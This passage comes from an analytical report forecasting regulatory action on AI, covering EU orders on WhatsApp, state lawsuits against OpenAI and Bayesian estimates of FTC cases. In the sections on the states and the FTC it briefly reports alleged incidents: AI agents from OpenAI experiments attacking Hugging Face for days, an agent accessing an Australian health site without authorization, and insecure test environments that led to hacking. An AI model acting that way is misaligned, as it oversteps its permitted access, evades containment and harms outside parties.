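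The European Commission opened its own investigation on December 4, 50 days after the policy change. In February it sent Meta a statement of objections, which formally sets out the suspected violation. Meta let rivals back in on March 4 but charged them a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. After more objections in April and a hearing in May, the Commission ordered Meta on June 9, 2026, to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order came just under eight months after the policy change and will last until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest.

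The Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests a renewed willingness to use it. Competition chief Teresa Ribera said in her press remarks on the order that the Commission would do the same "if similar circumstances arise".

Those circumstances were unusually convenient for enforcement. Meta had set a date for the ban, the excluded companies were ready to complain, and the remedy was to restore the old terms. Enforcement would be harder if fixing a suspected violation required a new technical system.

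The EU's General Court may also suspend or annul the order, which Meta appealed in August 2026 (Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). Steptoe, a law firm, notes that Meta could dispute the order's urgency and that the court suspended an earlier interim order, against the data company IMS Health, in 2001. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the fee had restored meaningful access, MLex reports.

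### Publishers against Google's AI answers

Google's AI Overviews places AI-generated summaries above search links, and its AI Mode answers questions in conversation. Both draw on publishers' articles, and readers who get their answer from Google may never visit the publishers' sites. In December 2025, about nine months after AI Overviews reached several EU countries, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses this content without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI models while YouTube bars rival developers from doing the same (*Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). According to heise, Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation".

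Britain was the first to act on the publishers' complaint. In June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search, and Google introduced the option worldwide the same day. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that this may not settle the matter, because a publisher who opts out protects its articles but may disappear from the part of the page that readers see first.

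The Commission asked publishers over the summer whether they would use the option. Five French publishing groups complained in late October, three months after the features launched in France. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open. The Commission has not imposed interim measures on Google. Its harder task is to decide what fair payment would be, since it can't simply order a return to earlier terms.

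### Britain's reviews of partnerships

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal in which one company gains only "material influence" over another, a lower bar than control. This made it the regulator best placed to challenge AI partnerships, but it cleared the deal or closed the case every time it examined one.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection in July 2024, four months after Microsoft hired the company's staff. The CMA decided that hiring a team and licensing its technology could count as a merger, but cleared the deal that September because it found no threat to competition. That year it also concluded that it had no power to review Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral or Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

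The CMA asked for comments on Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 and took 15 months to close the matter. It thought Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review. A first-stage British merger review must finish within 40 working days, but the CMA can gather information without a time limit before that period starts.

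Britain now relies more on a newer power, which lets the CMA give a powerful company "strategic market status" in a market and then set rules for its conduct without proving that it broke the law. The CMA gave Google that status in search in October 2025, eight months before the order on AI answers. Microsoft's business software could be next, according to *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog over alleged dominance* (Hale, 2026). The timing of a status investigation is easier to forecast than that of a monopoly case, because the law limits the investigation to nine months unless the CMA extends it.

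### Months to a formal step

| Matter | Counting from | Formal step | Months | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI partnerships, FTC | January 2023, large Microsoft investment in OpenAI | January 2024, study | 12 | Report, no case |
| Microsoft, FTC | October 2019, cloud license terms that rivals dispute | November 2024, investigation revealed | 61 | No public case |
| RealPage, Justice Department | October 2022, press exposure | August 2024, suit | 22 | Settled |
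| WhatsApp, Italy | October 2025, new terms | December 2025, interim order | 2 | EU order also covers Italy |
| WhatsApp, European Commission | October 2025, new terms | June 2026, interim order | 8 | On appeal, investigation open |
| Google's AI answers, European Commission | March 2025, launch in several EU countries | December 2025, investigation | 9 | Open |
| Google's AI answers, Britain | August 2024, British launch | June 2026, order | 22 | Opt-out available |
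| Microsoft and Inflection, Britain | March 2024, deal | July 2024, merger review | 4 | Cleared |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, Britain | January 2023, large investment | December 2023, request for comments | 11 | Closed |

Europe looks much faster than the United States partly because the European Commission announces an investigation when it opens one, whereas in the United States the first official public step is often the lawsuit. Europe's interim orders are a real difference, because an American agency would have to persuade a judge to grant a preliminary injunction and seldom asks for one in monopoly cases.

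### Acting early or waiting

Ribera argues that waiting can make a case pointless. Some markets tip, meaning one company gets so far ahead that users, data and developers gather around it and rivals can't recover. She said slow action in earlier technology markets might have left dominant companies too entrenched to challenge. The Google search case fits her argument because the remedies came almost 13 years after the FTC first dropped its investigation of the company. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that even then the courts left Google's competitive weapons in place.

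The opposing argument is that regulators can't tell which markets will tip. When the FTC closed its Google investigation, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Web Users Dodge Bullet as FTC Closes Google Probe* (2013) credited the "vigorous state of competition on the Internet". The later monopoly ruling weakens that claim but doesn't refute it, because the ruling concerned other practices. Generative AI then gave Google its strongest competition in years, without any regulator planning it. Early orders can also help the wrong companies. Meta told Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, that the Commission had given OpenAI and other giants a paid service for free.

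Which argument is stronger depends on how much harm a mistaken order would do. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a market will tip without action, causing 50 units of harm, and that an early order would prevent it. The order then prevents 10 units of expected harm. If restoring old terms does 5 units of harm when the market would have stayed competitive, the expected harm of the order is 4, and the regulator should act. If a breakup does 40 units of harm in that case, the expected harm is 32, and the regulator should wait. The WhatsApp order is an example of the first kind, and the breakup that the Justice Department sought from Google was an example of the second.

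If regulators accept Ribera's argument, more interim orders should follow in Europe, usually within a year of a sudden change that shuts out rivals. To act on it, American agencies would have to sue while AI markets are still unsettled, and they have shown little sign of doing so. If the skeptics are right, regulators will keep closing inquiries as the partnerships under review change, and judges will grant narrower remedies than the government requests because new competitors will have appeared by the time they rule. The American record since 2024 fits the skeptics' view better, while the European record on WhatsApp fits Ribera's.

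Usage on WhatsApp may also show who is right about the market. If many Europeans use rival assistants there by June 2029, Ribera will have a strong argument that the ban would have harmed competition. If hardly anyone does, because people reach ChatGPT and its competitors through those assistants' own apps, the order will have protected access to WhatsApp that rivals did not need.

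## States, private plaintiffs and foreign data regulators

Italy and the European Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp while American agencies were still collecting documents about other companies. Many enforcers have overlapping powers, so when one holds back, another may act first. The slower one may then follow because it has new evidence or because inaction has become embarrassing, or it may leave the problem to the other and put its staff elsewhere. The standard example of one enforcer prompting another to act is the American mutual fund scandal of 2003.

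### Market timing in 2003

An American mutual fund usually sets its price once a day, at 4 p.m. New York time. Market timers trade in and out of a fund quickly to exploit prices that have gone stale, at the expense of its long-term investors. Late traders place orders after 4 p.m. but get that day's price, which is illegal. In the summer of 2003, a former colleague of the people behind the hedge fund Canary Capital told the office of New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, about Canary's late trading. On September 3, Spitzer announced a $40 million settlement with Canary and named fund companies that had accommodated its trades.

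The SEC brought its first case on September 16, 13 days later, against a Bank of America broker who had handled Canary's late trades. On October 28, the SEC and Massachusetts both charged the fund company Putnam. A Putnam employee had taken evidence to the SEC's Boston office that spring, but the office did nothing with it, and he later went to the state.

The SEC already had the legal power it needed to pursue market timing. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that SEC examiners had not looked for it because they thought other risks were greater. New York gave the SEC a lead and a reason to change its priorities, and the SEC could then move quickly. The resulting cases continued for years and included the 2008 *Gabelli* suit, which the Supreme Court later used to decide when the five-year limitations period starts.

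New York's Martin Act of 1921 helped Spitzer because it lets the attorney general bring a civil fraud case without proving intent. Acting fast also had a downside, since in 2005 a jury acquitted the broker of most of the state's criminal charges.

### Texas and the FTC, one week apart

On September 18, 2024, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products.

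One week later the FTC announced Operation AI Comply. The agency must have prepared its five cases long before, so the timing isn't evidence that Texas prompted them. None of the five was against Pieces, and no federal case against the company has become public. Texas and the FTC were probably responding to the same surge in AI marketing.

### Chatbots and image generators

Sometimes a federal agency acts first and a state then brings the case. The FTC referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department in January 2025. The department has not publicly sued, but Utah sued Snap that June and included allegations about the My AI chatbot. A federal step that doesn't lead to a lawsuit can therefore be a useful sign that a state may bring one.

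Private plaintiffs acted before regulators against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. A mother sued in October 2024 over her son's suicide. Several states then began investigating, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The FTC began a market study of companion chatbots in September 2025, 11 months after the suit. Kentucky sued in January 2026, alleging that the company marketed the service as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material (Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026)).

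Character.AI later filed for bankruptcy, and on October 14, 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users' data and children's safety in any sale. They pointed out that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors' access that the company had adopted voluntarily. The FTC had studied the company but had not publicly charged it, and a federal case could now win much less.

State and local officials have also acted against AI image generators. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several "nudify" websites, which make fake nude pictures of real people. One operator agreed in June 2025 to pay $100,000. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI over sexualized images made by its Grok chatbot, and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Regulators in Britain and the EU also opened investigations that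 month. The FTC announced no case against xAI at the time.

### The states against OpenAI

Florida moved faster than federal agencies normally do. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 2026 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). On April 21 he announced a criminal investigation, after prosecutors reviewed the chats between ChatGPT and the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University (Florida Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 53 days after announcing the first investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive or unfair trade practices.

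OpenAI had Florida's suit moved to federal court. About two months later, in September, a judge sent it back, holding that state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law did not give the federal court jurisdiction (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)).

On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues, to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported that the motion cited the Hugging Face attack and an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. OpenAI answered that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The company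 had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which may make the request look less urgent to a judge. No ruling had become public by early December.

#### Eleven suits

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas sued the company and Altman later that month over ChatGPT safety claims (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California followed in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). At least eleven states have now sued. More could, since 42 attorneys general were investigating the company in June (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026).

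The eight states that sued OpenAI in October share the same counsel, and large passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A forecaster therefore shouldn't count the suits as eight separate judgments about the evidence. The states also had a recent success to copy, since Meta had agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

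The states filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. They want civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until specific safeguards are in place. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so the suits are hard to dismiss as a partisan attack on the president's AI policy. A Republican FTC chairman would find it easier to follow their lead than California's.

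Several of the claims resemble theories the FTC could use. Arizona alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers about safety and human oversight, tested its product inadequately, and hid hacking incidents caused by badly secured test environments. Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. When OpenAI asks state judges to dismiss these claims, their rulings will be the first good evidence of whether old consumer law applies to a frontier developer's safety practices. The rulings won't bind the FTC, but it can learn from them without spending its own resources.

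The states could file quickly because they relied mostly on evidence that was already public, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. They will have to collect the rest during the lawsuits. Attorneys general also don't need a commission vote, and most must win elections. A quick state filing is therefore weaker evidence of a strong case than an SEC complaint filed after two years of subpoenas.

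#### Did Florida draw in the FTC?

Florida's case may have added some pressure, but there is no public evidence that the FTC acted because of it. The FTC's investigation probably began within weeks of Florida's suit, and the agency confirmed it two days after Florida's motion. The FTC sent out its demands on the day the eight states sued, but the demands were too long for staff to have written that day. The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, which Florida did not sue. The export-control dispute and the Hugging Face attack explain the FTC's interest at least as well as Florida's case does.

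### Shareholders and other private plaintiffs

Shareholders have sued over AI claims far more often than the SEC has. Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School's Securities Class Action Clearinghouse recorded seven such class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Plaintiffs typically allege that a company exaggerated its AI and that its share price fell when the truth came out.

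Many of these suits are too recent to have an outcome. In securities class actions generally, judges dismiss a little under half, most of the others settle, and fewer than one in a hundred reach a verdict. Early rulings on companies' claims about AI have depended on how specific those claims were. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let investors in the online lender Upstart continue their suit over its statements about how much better its AI model was than traditional credit scores, but rejected their complaints about vaguer praise.

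These shareholder suits have been a poor predictor of SEC charges. Only two of the SEC's eleven AI cases, Kubient and Presto, concerned companies that had been listed, so the SEC has followed at most two of the 34 class actions, or 6 percent. That figure could rise, because SEC cases against listed companies are slow. Prosecutors have followed at least one suit. Shareholders of iLearningEngines sued in late 2024, after a short seller questioned its revenue, and its officers were indicted in April 2026.

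A class action predicts an SEC investigation better than it predicts charges. For an AI company, the most informative suit would be one that quotes former employees or internal documents, because a complaint based only on a drop in the share price and a press release gives the SEC little information it couldn't find itself.

Private suits about harm have also become common. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer, counts dozens against OpenAI. The group Tech Justice Law had helped bring a dozen of them in California before it filed four more on October 14. California courts have combined many of these suits into one proceeding. A public-interest suit over the Hugging Face breach was filed in September 2026, within about ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure and before the eight state complaints that cite the attack. Such suits can bring out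 internal documents, which are probably more useful to the FTC than the filing itself.

### Italy and ChatGPT

The fastest official action against a major AI product came from a privacy regulator. On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on April 28 after publishing more information about its use of data, offering people a way to object and adding an age check.

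The Garante could move this quickly for several reasons:

- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an authority limit or ban data processing while it investigates.
- A company must be able to show that it has a legal basis for using personal data. The Garante didn't have to prove that ChatGPT had deceived or injured anyone.
- OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time. If it had, the authority in that country would normally have led the case, as Ireland's does for many American technology companies.
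- Ten days earlier, the ChatGPT bug that the FTC later asked about had exposed some users' data, which gave the Garante an obvious reason to act.

The Garante also had experience, having issued a similar order against Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023. It moved even faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's app becoming popular worldwide.

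The Garante took much longer to punish OpenAI than to stop it. It announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, almost 21 months after the order, which is close to the average length of an SEC case. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. OpenAI had opened an Irish office in the meantime, so Ireland's regulator would now normally take the lead. An emergency order is therefore a sign that a regulator is worried, and forecasters should estimate separately whether a penalty will follow and survive in court.

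In April 2023, within weeks of Italy blocking ChatGPT, Canada and Spain opened investigations and European regulators formed a joint task force. None of the other authorities blocked it. The FTC had sent OpenAI its first demand for information by July.

### Another enforcer's case as a leading sign

The table sets these AI matters beside the 2003 scandal.

| Matter | Who acted first | Federal response |
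|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund trading | New York, September 2003 | SEC case 13 days later |
| ChatGPT and personal data | Italy, March 2023 | FTC investigation by July 2023, no case |
| Pieces Technologies | Texas, September 2024 | None known |
| Character.AI | Private plaintiff, October 2024 | FTC study after 11 months, no case |
| Snap's My AI | FTC, January 2025 | No federal suit; Utah sued in June 2025 |
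| Grok's images | California, January 2026 | No case known |
| OpenAI and safety | Florida, June 2026 | FTC investigation within weeks, no case so far |

Someone other than a federal regulator acted first in five of the six AI matters. A federal inquiry of some kind followed in three of those five, but no federal enforcement action is known to have followed in any. The sample is small and made up of famous episodes, and the newest matter is only six months old. Still, another enforcer's case looks like a fairly good sign of a federal investigation and a weak sign of federal charges.

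The 2003 case was different because New York exposed clear violations in an industry the SEC supervised directly, and the SEC's leaders wanted to catch up. A state suit should raise a forecast most when it reveals new evidence and the federal agency's leaders already agree with its legal theory. A forecaster might give the FTC a 10 percent chance of charging a company within two years, and think state suits are twice as common in matters that lead to a federal case as in similar matters that don't. A state suit would then raise the estimate to 18 percent. Further suits by states that share lawyers and evidence should add very little.

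A state settlement can make a federal case less likely. In the earlier example of a developer that broke a safety promise, the FTC's case scored 1.0 per 1,000 staff hours. If evidence from a state suit halved the hours and the state's claims took 30 percent of the original value, the score would rise to 1.4. If the states then won a settlement that took 80 percent of the original value, the score would fall to 0.4, and the FTC would probably spend its time on something else. Forecasters should raise the chance of a federal case when states sue with new evidence, and lower it if OpenAI reaches a broad settlement with the states first.

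## Turning the evidence into probabilities

New evidence from a state suit might raise the chance of a federal case from 10 percent to 18 percent, but neither figure means much until the forecaster defines "federal case." The arithmetic is simple, and most errors come from a vague question or from counting the same news several times.

### Questions with a clear answer

A forecast question should name the agency, the event, the kind of defendant, the deadline and the source that will decide the answer. "Will the FTC sue a company that builds AI models in 2026?" covers nearly all of this but leaves out the subject of the suit. According to Newsroom America, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon, which builds such models, on August 31 over prices in its advertising auctions. The answer is therefore yes, even though the suit has nothing to do with AI.

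A better version of the question would be: "By December 31, 2027, will the FTC announce a complaint or consent order alleging that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or an affiliate broke Section 5 through its testing or containment of AI models, or its statements about their safety? The answer will be based on FTC press releases." The word "affiliate" matters because one developer can consist of several legal entities. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

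It helps to decide in advance how to count ambiguous outcomes. The FTC may refer a complaint to the Justice Department, as it did with Snap, so the question should say whether a referral counts. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes how the FTC might also charge a developer with secretly steering a model's answers to comply with a state law. People would disagree about whether that is a safety case.

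Good Judgment Open's *When will the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) file a civil complaint* (2023), a question on a public forecasting site about when the FTC would file a complaint against OpenAI, defined well what would count. Both court and administrative complaints counted, and a sealed complaint counted only once it was unsealed. Manifold's *Will the FTC inquiry into Microsoft/OpenAI and Amazon/Google/Anthropic relationships*, a market where people bet play money, instead resolves according to whether its author believes the inquiry had a "non-negligible impact on ai timelines or level of catastrophic risk". Its price of 11 percent is therefore partly a forecast of the author's opinion.

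A question about the number of cases has to specify which announcement counts, because one case can produce several. The FTC announced charges against Cox Media Group in May 2026 and final orders in August (FTC, 2026). A question about money has to specify whether it counts the judgment or the payment. Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026) notes that the $18 million judgment against Air AI came with a payment of only $50,000.

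### A frequent event

For an event that has happened many times, a forecaster can start from its average rate. DLA Piper counted 13 FTC cases over AI washing from the start of 2024 to May 21, 2026, which is about 28.7 months, or 0.45 cases a month. If cases arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × months)

where e is about 2.718. Over three months one would expect 1.36 cases, so the chance of at least one is 74 percent.

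But five of the cases were not independent, because they all came from one decision to hold a sweep, Operation AI Comply. Treating them as one event leaves nine events and lowers the chance to 61 percent. Clustering doesn't change the average number of cases per month, but it puts them on fewer dates, so more quarters have none. A forecast of whether the FTC will bring any case should therefore use the nine events, and a forecast of how many it will bring should use the 13 cases.

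The count's end date also makes the rate look higher than it is, because DLA Piper published its total in response to a new case, so the period ends with one. No AI washing case is known from the six months after Cox, though small ones are easy to miss. The table repeats the calculation with later end dates and other counts.

| What is counted | Events | Months | Chance of at least one in three months |
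|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, to May 21, 2026 | 13 | 28.7 | 74% |
| The same, with the sweep as one event | 9 | 28.7 | 61% |
| All cases, to early December 2026 | 13 | 35.1 | 67% |
| The same, with the sweep as one event | 9 | 35.1 | 54% |
| Only cases after January 3, 2025, to early December 2026 | 5 | 23.1 | 48% |
| More than a dozen cases in 2025 alone | At least 13 | 12 | At least 96% |

The last row comes from Fleischaker (2026), *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a law firm's post that counts more than a dozen FTC cases "associated with AI washing" in 2025. DLA Piper's count is inconsistent with that figure. Fleischaker probably includes schemes in which AI was a minor part of the sales pitch, but the post doesn't list its cases. The choice between the two definitions changes the forecast far more than any refinement of the formula would.

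We estimate a 55 percent probability for the next three months under DLA Piper's definition. This is slightly above the 48 percent for the period since January 2025, which is the most relevant period because nearly all of it falls under the present leadership. We set our estimate higher to allow for a case or two that may have been missed.

### An event that has not happened

No FTC complaint against a frontier developer over its safety practices had become public by early December 2026. Dividing zero cases by the 48 months since ChatGPT's release gives a rate of zero, which can't be right. Four years without a case show that such cases are rare but don't rule out a future one.

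The usual remedy is to combine the record with a prior, meaning a belief about the rate held before looking at the data. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is a common choice for people who know very little at the start. It gives the same answer whether one thinks in terms of cases per month or months per case. In practice it works like having already seen half a case. After n events in T months, the chance of at least one more in the next t months is

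chance = 1 − (T ÷ (T + t))^(n + ½)

With no events in 48 months, the chance of at least one in the next 12 is 1 − (48/60)^0.5, or about 11 percent. Counting from July 2023, when the FTC first demanded information from OpenAI, gives 12 percent. The choice of prior matters more than the start date. A prior that treats every possible rate as equally likely in effect starts with one case instead of half a case, and gives 20 percent.

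#### Allowing for the open investigation

The FTC's current investigation should raise the 11 percent estimate only to the extent that it differs from the earlier one, because the FTC also had OpenAI under a demand for 41 of the 48 months behind that figure. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) describes the earlier demand as covering deceptive practices "relating to risks of harm to consumers", which is close to the present subject. The latest known step in the current investigation is the demand for testimony that Curi reported in October.

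This time the FTC is asking two companies instead of one, its demands are longer, it has confirmed the investigation publicly, and executives have to testify. According to Curi, the agency also plans to send demands to outside AI organizations. We judge that steps like these are about 2.5 times as common when a case follows as when none does. To apply this ratio, we convert the starting probability of 11 percent to odds (the chance of a case divided by the chance of none), which gives 0.118. Multiplying by 2.5 gives odds of 0.295, or a probability of 23 percent.

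A second method is to estimate the chance that the investigation ever leads to a case, then multiply it by the chance that such a case comes by the end of 2027. About 22 percent of the matters the SEC finished in fiscal 2025 led to charges. No comparable figure exists for the FTC, but publicity and the number of demands make this investigation more serious than an average SEC matter, so a 40 percent chance of a case is reasonable. The Equifax and Facebook investigations ended 22 and 16 months after the FTC confirmed them, and the end of 2027 is only 15 months after this confirmation. If 40 percent of eventual cases come within 15 months, the chance of a case by the end of 2027 is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

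### Counting each cause once

The first method still leaves out attention, politics, industry influence and staff. A forecaster who adjusts for each of them separately will usually end up with too high a probability, because one often leads to another. The attack on Hugging Face produced headlines, both led to state suits and White House pressure, and all of these probably affected how many demands the FTC sent. A forecaster who raises the estimate because of the demands has already accounted for much of the rest.

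Two checks prevent most double counting. The first is whether the cause was already present in the reference class, the set of past cases behind the starting probability. OpenAI and its rivals lobbied for much of the past four years, so a forecaster should adjust only for the growth in their lobbying. The second is whether the cause would still change the estimate for someone who already knew about the demands, as a whistleblower with internal documents would but headlines mostly wouldn't.

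In the next table, we start from odds of 0.118 and multiply them by one factor for each consideration. The factors are our judgments, except for the 0.55, which comes from the 44.7 percent reduction Lambert found for banks that lobbied.

| Consideration | Factor if treated as separate | Factor if counted once | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New demands and testimony | 2.5 | 2.5 | None, this is the evidence closest to a case |
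| Public attention | 2 | 1 | It worked mainly through the demands |
| State suits | 2 | 1.1 | They concern many of the same incidents |
| White House policy | 1.5 | 1 | The demands already reflect it |
| Lobbying | 0.55 | 0.9 | The companies lobbied before too |
| Staff shortages | 0.8 | 0.8 | None, the FTC is smaller than for most of the period |
| Resulting chance | 44% | 19% | |

State suits still justify a small increase in probability because some may supply evidence that the FTC lacks. California's complaint, dated November 16 in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public its experiments ran under strict control, and that the company learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.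 If California can prove this, it will have established much of what a federal case over a broken safety promise would need.

Other suits are weaker evidence. Texas sued OpenAI on October 23, eleven days before an election in which its attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the Senate. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, describes the race as close and notes that Paxton had sued or settled with several technology companies in the previous year. A candidate with that record might well have sued OpenAI even without unusually strong evidence.

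White House policy is the hardest factor to judge because it could make enforcement more or less likely. In October the president's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately, and those reports could give the FTC new leads. But the administration also wants to avoid burdening AI innovation and has negotiated with developers instead of suing them. We use a factor of 1 only because we don't know which effect will be larger.

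The factor for staff shortages is well above zero because the FTC can still bring large cases. It sued Amazon in August and reached a $100 million settlement with the fashion retailer Shein in November 2026.

The two methods give 19 percent and 16 percent. They aren't independent, since the same people chose the inputs to both, but a large gap would have suggested that one of them was wrong. We use 18 percent.

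### How earlier forecasts did

The standard way to score a probability is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent earns 0.25. (Some sites, including Good Judgment Open, add up the errors on every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.)

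Public forecasts of AI enforcement are scarce, and few include a number. Good Judgment Open's question about an FTC complaint against OpenAI drew 193 forecasts from 39 people between July 2023 and July 2024, and the FTC filed no complaint. The question's most accurate forecaster beat the crowd by only about 0.03, which suggests that the crowd was fairly close to the truth for most of the year. The crowd's final forecast of 100 percent for the right answer is not evidence of skill, because everyone could see the answer by the last day.

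Two Manifold markets have also passed their deadlines. In July 2025, *Will the FTC force OpenAI to delete any mainline GPT models* gave a 7 percent chance that this would happen by the end of the year, and *Will the FTC force OpenAI to delete any mainline DALL-E models*, about the company's image generators, gave 11 percent. Neither happened, because the FTC never charged the company.

Professional outlooks usually express confidence in words. *Capitol Forum's Tech Policy 2026 Predictions* (2026), published by a news service for investors, predicted with "medium-high" confidence that Judge Leonie Brinkema would break up Google's advertising technology business, and with "high" confidence that the government would appeal the remedy in the Google search case. Brinkema declined to break up the business, and the government did appeal. Scoring these predictions requires guessing what probabilities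 the words meant.

| Forecast | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC makes OpenAI delete a GPT model in 2025 (Manifold) | 7% | No | 0.005 |
| FTC makes OpenAI delete a DALL-E model in 2025 (Manifold) | 11% | No | 0.012 |
| Judge breaks up Google's advertising technology (The Capitol Forum) | 70%, our reading of "medium-high" | No | 0.49 |
| Government appeals the Google search remedy (The Capitol Forum) | 90%, our reading of "high" | Yes | 0.01 |

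The Capitol Forum's average is 0.25, the same as someone who answered 50 percent to both questions. Two questions are far too few to judge a forecaster by. The outlook also said there was "no indication of significant tech-related enforcement cases on the horizon" at the FTC, less than eight months before the Amazon suit. That remark supported a different prediction and had no confidence level of its own, so it can't be scored.

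DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) recalls a successful prediction by the firm. On August 5, 2025, the firm suggested that the FTC might go after claims about AI agents or productivity, and twenty days later the agency charged Air AI over both. But "might" would have been just as true if the FTC had done nothing. If it meant 30 percent, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49, and if it meant 80 percent, the score is 0.04, where lower is better.

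Manifold's Brier scores look excellent mainly because rare events usually don't happen. The FTC would have had to bring a case against OpenAI before it could order the company to delete a model. In July 2025, the Jeffreys calculation gave about an 8 percent chance of even a complaint by the end of the year. A 7 percent chance of deletion would mean that nearly every possible complaint led to a deletion order within months. The markets' probabilities were probably too high, but that error barely affects the Brier scores.

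The Jeffreys calculation can be scored too. On November 30 of each year, it would have put the chance of an FTC safety case in the next 12 months at 29 percent in 2023, 18 percent in 2024 and 13 percent in 2025. No case came, so its average score is 0.046. That is worse than the Manifold markets' score and reflects a weakness of the formula, which gives high estimates when the record is short. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, it would have given 38 percent for the following year. Forecasting zero every time would have earned a perfect score so far, but would earn the worst possible score in the year a case came.

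### Estimates to the end of 2027

We made the estimates below in early December 2026, and each covers the period to December 31, 2027. We calculated each starting figure from the reference class, using the Jeffreys formula for a period of about 13 months. The range in parentheses shows how much the estimate would change under other reasonable choices of reference class and adjustment.

| Event | Reference class | Adjustments | Estimate | News that would change it |
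|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Securities** | | | | |
| SEC brings a new AI washing case, leaving out investment scams that only use AI as bait | One since January 2025 (49%); seven since March 2024 (92%) | Up from the lower figure: new director's interest, fraud cases due in 2027 | 75% (55–90%) | Up: charges against another startup founder's peers or suppliers. Down: no rise in standalone actions by late 2027 |
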